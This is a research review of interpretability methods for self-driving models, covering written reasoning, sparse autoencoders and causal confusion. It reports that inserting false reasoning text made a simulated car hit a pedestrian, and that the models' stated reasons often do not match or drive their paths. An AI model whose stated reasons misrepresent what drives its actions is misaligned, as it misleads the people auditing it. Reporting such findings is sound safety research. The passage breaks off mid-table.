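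The map shows where the car should not be, but not why. The cost of 9 may come from a pedestrian, a puddle or a shadow. Displaying detected objects on top of the map doesn't reliably show the cause if the network computes both from the same hidden features. The network can then put a high cost on an empty patch of road, or detect a pedestrian without raising the cost there. In that case, only the cost map is a built-in explanation of the choice between paths.

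Recent systems mix these designs. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can plan in three ways. In the most elaborate, it predicts six maps of the surrounding traffic at half-second intervals. It drafts a path using the hidden states behind these maps, and the predicted obstacles and detected boxes then help refine it. The readable outputs therefore affect the refinement, but the first draft can bypass them. In the simplest mode, the model draws a path without predicting any traffic maps. To find out how much a displayed obstacle affected the path, an engineer would have to remove it, leave the hidden states unchanged and measure how far the path moved.

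### From annotated drives to driving models that write

Written reasons for driving began as descriptions of what human drivers did. The BDD-X dataset (2018) adds a natural-language explanation of each manoeuvre to recorded drives. A model trained on such data learns to give reasons that sound plausible. Later datasets such as DriveLM split the text into questions about perception, prediction and planning. According to *NaviDriveVLM* (2026), most earlier work still used reasoning as an auxiliary explanation, not as a separate stage that control depended on.

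NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, has a language model with 8.2 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 2.3 billion. It writes a sentence of reasoning, such as one about nudging left to gain clearance from construction cones, and outputs a path of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* presents this text as an explanation of the driving decision that helps with safety audits. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, cautions that reasoning does not necessarily cause the path that follows it.

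### Reasons before, after and beside the action

Text that a model writes after choosing a path cannot have influenced that path. The text may still describe the choice correctly, but the design does not guarantee it. The same is true of text from a parallel branch. Manalu and colleagues point out that OmniDrive's planner does not take the written reasoning as input. The driving model OneVL plans from hidden "latent" reasoning, and an auxiliary decoder produces the readable text afterwards. Patapati and colleagues argue that producing actions and reasons in the same pass through the network eliminates mismatches between them. But their model reads the steering from one token and starts the explanation from another, so either could change without the other.

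Writing the reason first makes influence possible but not certain. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the usual design as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

where o is what the model observes, z is the text and a is the path. The last factor contains both z and o, so the model can take everything it needs from the images and ignore the text. In the strict version that they define, the text is a chain of statements z_1 to z_K. Each statement depends only on the one before it, and the path depends only on the last. The images then have no other route to the path. Alpamayo does not meet this condition, because its path decoder reads the visual features as well as the text.

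### Agreement between words and path

A simple check is to compare the move described in the text with the path the model plans. Manalu and colleagues took all outputs that described a move to the left or right and recorded on which side the planned path ended. For AutoVLA, a model that writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence, the path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, it matched in 71 of 155, slightly less than half.

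The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because a path that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, therefore had people judge 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs in the context of the road. They found 50 of the written reasons unreliable, usually because the text described something that the camera images did not support. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The path did not match the text for 26 of the 100 reliable reasons. Yu and colleagues selected their scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

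Such mismatches are a useful warning even if the text doesn't influence the path. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. A monitor could raise an alarm when the text and path don't match, although Yu and colleagues report frequent false alarms.

A model's stated reasons can agree with its planned path even if the path doesn't depend on them, because the same image can produce both. Identifying the right reasons also doesn't guarantee the right plan. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and the scores did not correlate with the accuracy of the models' paths, although a sample this small could reveal only a strong correlation.

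### Changing the written reason

A better test changes the text and keeps the images the same. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with dots, or rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased the text and subtracted the resulting shift in the path. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures are average distances in metres, with the paraphrase shift subtracted in the two middle columns.

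| Model and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA nearly always drove in its stated direction, yet it reacted more to missing text than to text with the opposite meaning. Changes in meaning had the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5, even though it seemed to contradict itself half the time. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and driving weak because even this largest effect is only 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a strict comparison, since a car without cameras has almost nothing to plan with. Rewriting the stated decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path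 2.09 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is enough to matter on a road.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers inserted text about a car ahead while Alpamayo 1.5 drove along an empty road. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than without the insertion. Reinserting the model's own text by the same procedure did not change the predicted path, so the procedure itself was not the cause.

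The same team inserted text saying that the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but had always stopped without the inserted text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. CARLA's images differ from the real recordings that Alpamayo learned from, which probably made the model rely on the text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper bounds.

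Inserting one of ORION's own texts throughout a drive shortened the predicted distance by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846 metres. The path depended on the text but not on its meaning. Only deleting the reasoning and seeing the path change would not have revealed this.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) hid the reasoning from the path decoder on recordings of rare situations such as accidents and road closures. Alpamayo 1.5's average planning score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10, and that of the newer Alpamayo 2 rose from 5.06 to 5.10. This need not contradict the other Alpamayo results, because the scores measure how good the paths are, not how far each one moved. Hiding the text also differs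 from falsifying it, since the decoder can fall back on the images when the text is missing but can go wrong when it is false. Similarly, in Manalu and colleagues' figures for Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text had almost no effect, and rewriting the decision had the largest.

Text other than the model's reasoning can also influence its plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that driving models often plan from text supplied with the images. When the researchers falsified this text, GPT-4o described the scene correctly in its reasoning but planned a path that followed the false information.

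The experiments indicate that Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons influence its path, more strongly when the images are unclear, but do not fully determine it. The reasons fall short of a built-in explanation because a passenger or investigator reading one cannot tell whether it affected the path on that occasion.

### Training words and actions to agree

Developers have tried to strengthen the link between stated reasons and driving decisions during training. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) has the model fill in structured reasoning fields and uses fixed rules to reward the model when those fields match its final driving decision. Yu and colleagues' WorkDrive rewards agreement between the stated sideways manoeuvre and the path.

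Text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as strongly as it affected Alpamayo-R1, a difference Nguyen and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They note that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, and accounts differ on whether R1 was trained with reinforcement learning too.

Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for more than matching its path to its decision. They trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check five kinds of consistency, including whether the scene description fits the image and whether the justification supports the decision, and made its judgements part of the reward. On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs were consistent overall, compared with 43.4% after training on path error alone. The average path error was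 slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

Google's Gemini supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The team also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

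Rewarding a model for consistency between its stated reasons and its path cannot establish that the path follows from the reasons, because changing either one to match the other increases the reward. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Making the words binding

Wagner and colleagues also tried a design in which the planned path had to come from the written reasoning. Software extracted steering and acceleration commands from the text, and a simple model of vehicle motion turned them into a path. This raised the average score of eight of the ten models they tested but lowered Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 4.69. Even commands derived from the human expert's path scored only 5.93 out of 10, so a short list of commands evidently omits much of what good driving requires.

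Here the stated commands are a built-in explanation, because changing "slow down" to "keep speed" changes the path. Relying on them without other safeguards would be risky. A third of the Alpamayo reasons that Yu and colleagues examined were unreliable, and a car that must follow its stated commands will also follow the wrong ones.

If the model writes "slow down because the lane is closed", the software acts on "slow down" and discards the stated reason. The model may have written "slow down" for some other reason and added the lane closure because those words often appear together. For the stated reason to count as a built-in explanation, the command would also have to depend on it, and the images could affect the command only through it. An engineer could check whether the command depends on the reason by changing "closed" to "open" and having the model write the command again.

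## Can a finished driving network be broken down into readable features?

Written reasons are at best one influence on a planned path. A driving network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given scene, determine the path far more directly, but a neuron in a large network rarely has just one meaning. The same neuron might respond to pedestrians, red lights and wet asphalt. Researchers have therefore begun to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert these activations into a short list of features that people may be able to name.

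### Why one neuron has several meanings

If each neuron represented one property of the scene, a layer with d neurons could represent only d properties. A network can represent more by giving each property its own direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons, and using more directions than there are neurons. Researchers call this superposition. The properties interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as few are present at once. According to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), each coordinate of a layer in a robot policy mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several coordinates.

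A layer with two neurons can represent three properties. For example, a pedestrian might produce the activations (1, 0), a crosswalk (0, 1) and a red light (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both pedestrians and red lights, so its value alone is ambiguous. Even both values together can be ambiguous, because (0.6, 0.8) could come from a red light at full strength or from a pedestrian at strength 0.6 together with a crosswalk at 0.8.

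A sparse autoencoder would decode the activation as the red light rather than a half-hidden pedestrian on a faded crosswalk, because the red light takes one active property instead of two. This assumes that few properties are present at a time, so the result is wrong when the pedestrian and crosswalk are actually there.

### The loss and the top-k rule

Let x be the d activations of one layer. An encoder E turns them into a code z = E(x), with one number for each of m features. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of a matrix D, each multiplied by its entry in z:

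x ≈ x̂ = Dz

Normally m is larger than d. Training leaves the driving network unchanged and adjusts only E and D, to minimise

‖x − D E(x)‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term measures what the reconstruction loses. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them on.

Many autoencoders for driving networks use a top-k rule instead of the penalty. The encoder computes all m values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0. With k = 2, the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. Engineers can set the number of active features directly, but that number is the same for an empty motorway as for a crowded junction. Features that never reach the top k also stop learning, so developers usually add a loss term to reactivate them.

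Nobody specifies what the features should represent, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck define its concepts in advance.

### An autoencoder in front of the path scores

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard added sparse autoencoders to GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. They inserted the autoencoder directly before the scoring module, where the planner has already condensed the camera images, the car's motion and the route command into one vector per candidate path. Each path therefore gets its own list of features.

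They compared autoencoders of several sizes on GTRS. The driving score below is the combined result on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Higher scores are better.

| Features (active at once) | Variance of x retained | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | 0.524 |
| 64 (16) | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 (32) | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (64) | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (64) | 99.0% | 0.510 |
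| 1,024 (128) | 99.2% | 0.552 |

A high reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the planner still behaves like the original. The autoencoder with 128 features retained 98.1% of the variance, but the driving score fell by a fifth, so the lost 1.9% evidently mattered for choosing paths. With the largest autoencoder, the planner drove better than it did without one, although nobody had edited any feature.

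Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 features because its individual features most closely matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command. Its explanations are long because 64 features are active for every path, so a person comparing two paths would have to compare two lists of 64 entries.

They named each feature by retrieving the scenes that activated it most strongly. Grouping features with similar activity produced clusters for intersections and lane markings, for following other vehicles, and for straight roads. As further evidence, they used a form of relevance propagation to trace features back to the camera image. They warn that the resulting relevance maps can mislead, because a feature may represent lighting, weather or the car's own speed, none of which has a specific location in the image. In GTRS, the structure of the image network also tended to produce high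 relevance at the centre of the image, whatever the feature represented.

One discovery required no names. When they removed iPad's backward-facing camera, the features did not change, so the planner was apparently ignoring that camera.

### Attribution patching and activation patching

An active feature may have little to do with the decision, or may count against it. In one scene, GTRS had a highly active feature for the yellow road markings found at left turns. That feature lowered the score of the straight path that the planner chose.

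Motzkus and Bernhard measured such influences on each of GTRS's scoring heads, the separate outputs for progress, collisions, staying in the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and so on. Attribution patching estimates the influence of feature i on head h as

α_h,i = ∂f_h(z)/∂z_i × (z_i − z̄_i)

where f_h is the head's output and z̄_i is the feature's average over the dataset. One backward pass per head covers all features. Activation patching sets the feature to its average, recomputes the score and records the actual change:

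I_h,i = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i = z̄_i)|

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes another common version of activation patching, in which the replacement value comes from a run on a different input. Both versions need a separate run for each replacement, so Motzkus and Bernhard used attribution patching to shortlist features and activation patching to measure the shortlisted ones.

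Attribution patching can miss an influence that activation patching detects, as the braking function min(1, a + b) shows. Suppose a and b are now features that both average 0.1, and a scene has a clear pedestrian (a = 1) and a worn crosswalk (b = 0.5). The function is saturated, so both derivatives are 0 and attribution patching gives the pedestrian an influence of 0. Activation patching lowers a to its average of 0.1, which reduces the braking from 1 to 0.6, an influence of 0.4. A feature that matters mainly in saturated scenes could therefore be left off the shortlist. If b were also 1, activation patching would miss the pedestrian too, just as occlusion does.

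Motzkus and Bernhard then kept only the links that exceeded a set fraction of the strongest link to the same head. A group of features for "car ahead" influenced every head. That makes sense for progress and collisions, and the influence on the collision heads grew much stronger when the researchers analysed paths likely to hit the car ahead. However, one of these features also influenced the traffic-light head. Cars often stop close behind one another at lights, so the planner had apparently learned to estimate compliance with traffic lights partly from the car in front. Engineers could test this by removing the light from recorded scenes but keeping the car.

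### Suppressing three features

Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and ran the benchmark again:

| Score | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Combined driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
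| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The combined score was also higher than the original planner's 0.524. The car was less likely to leave the drivable area or cause a collision, but it made less progress. Traffic-light compliance, which the study lists among the improvements, hardly changed because it was already almost perfect.

The result shows that the three features affect driving, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers found and removed a fault. They report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation scenes but do not state that they chose the features on separate scenes. If they used the same scenes for both, part of the gain may not carry over to new roads. They also do not report suppressing three randomly chosen features for comparison. That control would matter because changing only the size of the autoencoder produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552.

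The study gives none of the three features a readable name. An engineer could have found them without understanding them, by searching for features that improve the score when suppressed.

### A post-hoc layer that the decision passes through

An autoencoder trained on a finished network is a post-hoc method. But in Motzkus and Bernhard's setup, the scoring heads receive the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, so every path score passes through the list of features. As with a concept bottleneck, an engineer can overwrite an entry and see exactly how the scores change. However, replacing x with x̂ changes the planner the engineer set out to explain and lowers its driving score.

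The alternative is to keep the original activations and add only the change that an edit produces:

x_edited = x + D(z_edited − z)

Without an edit, the network then behaves exactly as before. However, anything the autoencoder failed to capture still feeds into the decision, so the features explain only part of it.

### Choosing where to look

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that uses one front camera and gathers everything it needs in a single vector of 384 numbers, from which it proposes and scores 50 paths. That vector is an obvious place to apply an autoencoder. Theirs also has 384 features, so it cannot give every property its own feature if the planner represents more than 384 properties. At most 24 features are active at a time.

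Most of the features that often fired together formed four groups: left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. These groups recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without labels. This accuracy is partly expected, because the planner starts its vector from the route command and the car's recent motion. When the team varied the inputs separately, the command and motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14.3% alone and 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

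The team also tested whether features that respond to a visual cue cause the matching behaviour. They used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then raised each of these features directly and measured the planned braking. The direction of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, against about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edited image explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Some features were much more dependable. For example, raising feature 137 increased the planned braking in every scene where the team tested it.

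It is harder to know where to look in a larger model. Panda and colleagues, who removed objects from images shown to Alpamayo 1, also measured how each removal changed the activations at the language model's last position, just before the path decoder takes over. They compared this change with the change in path accuracy, splitting the removals at the median of each measure. If the two measures were unrelated, each of the four resulting groups would contain about 25% of the removals.

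The change at the last position and the change in the path's accuracy were both large in 33.0% of cases and both small in 33.1%, so the two measures were only loosely related. In another 16.9%, the removal had almost no effect at the last position but noticeably changed the path's accuracy. Panda and colleagues infer that its influence reached the decoder by another route. Random variation between sampled paths may explain some of these cases, since the rankings of objects also changed from run to run. Still, an autoencoder applied only at the last position could miss part of what determines the path. Panda and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders and activation patching as suitable tools but report no results from either.

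### Features grouped in blocks

An ordinary feature has one direction and varies only in strength. A car in an image also varies in other ways, such as orientation, so an autoencoder may split it across several features. Block-sparse methods group several directions into one unit. The block's strength can then indicate that a car is present, while the direction within the block indicates the type of car or its orientation.

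*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies blocks to three driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop and plan the car's path. These models divide each image into patches and represent each patch as a vector. The paper's method, spatialBSF, lets a block also contribute to neighbouring patches, because roads and other large objects span many patches. It makes a preliminary reconstruction, then uses the remaining error to revise the choice of blocks.

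Averaged over three layers of each model, spatialBSF retained 75.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75.1% for simpler blocks and 68.0% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Each method could use 64 units per patch, but a block contains four numbers and an ordinary feature only one, so the block methods could use four times as many numbers. This may explain much of their lead over the sparse autoencoder.

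To test what the units mean, the team built EARS-Graph, a set of 300 camera images with descriptions of the objects in them and how these relate, such as "car ahead in the same lane". Software generated the labels used for scoring. The benchmark has 11 tasks, and its overall score is

I = (4F + 5A_rel + 2A_state) / 11

F measures how well single units locate cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. A_rel covers relations between objects, and A_state covers whether a light is red or green and whether a car is moving. SpatialBSF had the highest strength-based score at 0.589, compared with 0.587 for another block method and 0.540 for the ordinary autoencoder. When the direction within each block was also used, the other block method scored 0.593 and spatialBSF 0.590.

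The scores for separate tasks are more informative than the total. In a version of spatialBSF trained on fewer scenes, the F1 score was 0.65 for locating roads, 0.32 for cars and only 0.05 for traffic lights. An engineer would mostly not find a usable "traffic light" block in these models. The tasks on relations and states use the whole reconstruction instead of single units, so success on them shows that the reconstruction preserves the information, not that any one block is readable.

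### Two avoided collisions

Tao and colleagues then edited blocks in SimWAM, one of the three models, in two scenes where its plan led to a simulated collision with a truck. In one scene, they added a direction within a block that responds to the rears of cars, and the car approached more slowly. In the other, they removed a block associated with roads, and the car slowed and took a different path. After the edits, neither car caused a collision in three runs with different random noise.

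The two demonstration scenes were selected from the data used to fit the blocks, and the team searched for edits that worked in them. Even if the scenes had been chosen at random, two successes out of two would be compatible with an edit that works only 22% of the time, since such an edit would succeed in both scenes about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Because the team selected the scenes and edits, the two successes don't even show that an edit works 22% of the time. The repeated runs show that the results do not depend on one random seed, but they add no new scenes. The simulation also covered only one four-second plan, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

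The edits changed the layer's activity by 10.34 times its entire original size in one scene and 2.54 times in the other. Removing one block can cause a change that large because the blocks' contributions partly cancel out. Such large changes may push the model far outside the range of activity it learned to handle.

It is also unclear how much the block's meaning contributed, because the team had fitted the added direction on another scene to slow the car down. The choice of direction mattered, since three random directions within the same block did not prevent the collision. A stricter control would be to fit a direction the same way within a block unrelated to vehicles.

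The supplement reports a fuller set of 16 collision cases from two models, all from the fitting data. The selected edits prevented the at-fault collision in 15 cases in the run used to choose them, and in 11 cases they did so in all three runs. The car also passed every other driving check, such as staying on the road and driving comfortably, in all three runs in only six cases. These results don't measure how often the same edits would cause problems in scenes where the original plan was safe.

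### Names that come afterwards

Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly can make the name too broad. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a network that identifies aircraft types in photographs. One feature's strongest examples mostly showed rear landing gear, but some showed the area around the engine, and all were of Boeing 737s. The feature might therefore be closer to "parts of a 737" than to the more natural label, "landing gear". Sharma compared suppressing selected features with suppressing random ones, and with reconstructing the activations without suppressing any. The second comparison separates a feature's effect from the damage done by the autoencoder itself.

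Tao and colleagues also tested the two blocks from their demonstrations on 122 other scenes. When fewer vehicles covered the lane ahead, the road block was more active and the vehicle block was less active. Both relationships weakened but persisted after the team accounted for differences between drives and for the visible areas of lanes, roads and vehicles. A name that implies predictions like these is easier to disprove than one based on a gallery of images. Clean names may not always exist, and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against assuming that a robot policy's features separate perfectly.

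Sharma's network classifies aircraft but does not control them. Sparse autoencoders appear to be untried on drone controllers. Verraest and colleagues built readouts into their racing drone, but these cover only quantities chosen beforehand, so they would not reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

### Features that change with retraining

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce different features, because it starts from random weights and different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. One run might produce a single feature for pedestrians on crosswalks, while another produces separate features for pedestrians and crosswalks. Leask and colleagues state this problem in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*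 (2025).

The size of the autoencoder also matters. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how strongly the car's speed, acceleration and route command correlated with the best-matching features. The average correlation was 0.71 with 64 features, 0.85 with 256 and 0.76 with 1,024 (128 active). They attribute the drop at 1,024 to the larger autoencoder spreading the same information over more features.

The driving studies provide little evidence on how much features vary between training runs. Gagvani and colleagues trained their autoencoders with one random seed, as did Tao and colleagues for their main comparison, and Motzkus and Bernhard report no repeated runs. Repeated training would be needed to tell whether "feature 177" reflects a stable part of the planner or just one autoencoder's way of dividing it up. Engineers could train several autoencoders on the same activations, match features by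 direction, and rely only on features that reappear and have the same effect on the path when suppressed.

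## What does each kind of explanation give engineers, and what does it cost?

A developer may have time to retrain an autoencoder several times, but a safety driver does not. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) groups explanations by how soon people need them. It allows milliseconds for feedback on a sudden obstacle, seconds for what the car has detected, and minutes to years for the analysis of a finished trip. The table applies a similar scale to five tasks.

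| Task | Time available | Saliency map | Perturbation study | Readable layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs before release | Days or longer | Suggests false cues to investigate | Tests a suspected cue | Exposes a false cue if the cue has a named unit |
| Choosing training data | Days or longer | Helps find scenes with the same suspicious highlight | Identifies edits that change the plan | Lets engineers search recordings by concept |
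| Monitoring at run time | Milliseconds | Fast methods can feed an automatic alarm | Usually too slow | Gives values with every decision |
| Supervising a test vehicle | Seconds | Marks a place but not an intention | Too slow | Can name a reason before the manoeuvre |
| Reconstructing a crash | Days to years | Easy to compute from recorded images | Tests whether an object affected the plan | Preserves the values used at the time, if the car logs them |

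In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) sort 84 publications by the role that explanation plays. Engineers may be able to formally verify models that are interpretable by design. They can also fit an interpretable substitute to an opaque model, but this gives no formal guarantee of safety. Interpretable monitors check an opaque model's output while it drives, which takes extra computation. Auxiliary explanations, such as attention maps, are by-products that take little effort to produce but usually reveal too little to improve safety. Interpretable methods can also generate dangerous traffic situations for testing a car before release.

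Few of these publications tested explanations on people. The review lists three user studies of readable designs, four of substitutes, and none of monitors or auxiliary explanations.

### A car that brakes for its own brake light

Networks that imitate human drivers are prone to a bug called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings but drives badly, whereas the same network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well.

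Suppose a recording has 10 frames a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in each minute, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then 99.7% accurate. It is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, or two of every 600 frames. But when the network drives, nobody else presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the car never brakes.

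*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the brake light, which is why the light predicts braking. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light would predict braking just as well in them.

Removing information can improve driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out human driving better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. The numbers varied widely, but it also needed more than twice as many interventions.

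*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two other forms of causal confusion. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy learns to repeat its previous action.

A saliency map may reveal that a network relies on the brake light, and an engineer can confirm this by masking the light and running the network again. A map of the camera image cannot reveal the inertia problem because speed is a separate input, so the engineer would have to change the speed input and see whether the car moves off. Neither test shows that the reliance is a mistake, because recognizing that requires knowing that human drivers brake for pedestrians, not the light.

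de Haan and colleagues look for the true causes by experiment. They train one network with a switch for each input variable, so that it can drive with any combination of variables hidden. They then try different combinations and keep those that earn high rewards or agree with an expert's answers. With 20 variables there are already 1,048,576 combinations. De Haan and colleagues fit a linear model to the results to guide the search, but *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the method's complexity still grows exponentially with the number of features. The method also needs variables that correspond to separate properties of the scene, which raw pixels do not.

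The problem remains unsolved. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form. The general remedy is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the policy gets into, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

### Finding a false cue before release

An engineer who has heard of the brake-light problem knows where to look. It is harder to find a false cue that nobody suspects.

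In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made the background a cue by placing every bird in a set of photographs against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and saliency maps from many methods highlighted them.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend it from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the flawed model. Participants more firmly rejected a model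 trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong.

In a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined cues that the user doesn't know about. They planted one of three cues (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

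The saliency maps usually marked the tag when it was in the image, even for models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. The methods also could not reliably show when a model used the blurred background.

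The researchers then asked 200 people to rate models using a ranking of influential training images, SmoothGrad, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept chosen by the user. A control group saw only predictions. The median recommendation for the flawed model was 4 in the control group and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people doubt the model but not reject it. When participants knew about the possible false cues, only those using TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2.

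*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown false cues. Zemni and colleagues' edited street scenes also offer some hope, because most people who saw them found the turn-right classifier's flaw. Each edit changed the classifier's answer, which showed that something in the edit affected it. With a saliency map, people have to guess whether the highlighted region affects the answer. The tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, but the results favour using maps to identify possible false cues and edited scenes to test them.

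### Choosing new training data

After finding a false cue, engineers can look for training scenes in which it is absent or misleading. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe how Nowak and colleagues used attention heat maps to find unsound detections of electric-bus chargers, then altered training images to make the detector more robust. Saliency maps are less useful for finding wrong labels. In the 2020 study, models trained with the right and the wrong label for the same image produced similar maps, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99.

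Engineers can search more systematically with a readable layer because it provides a value for every concept in every recording. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to inspect image classifiers and reject concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" for recognising water birds. The researchers compared three repairs: deleting the rejected concepts, deleting them and retraining on the original images, and deleting them and retraining on reweighted and altered images.

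For the last repair, they trained a helper model to tell the real data from a copy in which the labels had been shuffled. If η is the estimated probability that an image's combination of concepts and label comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

A water bird on a beach fits the usual pattern and might have η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25, while one on grass might have η = 0.8 and a weight of 4. The method also adds rejected backgrounds to some low-weight images, so the background becomes a less reliable clue.

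The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the group of images where it did worst. PIP-Net's concepts are typical image patches, while the other model's are words.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, ordinary retraining | Deleted, targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
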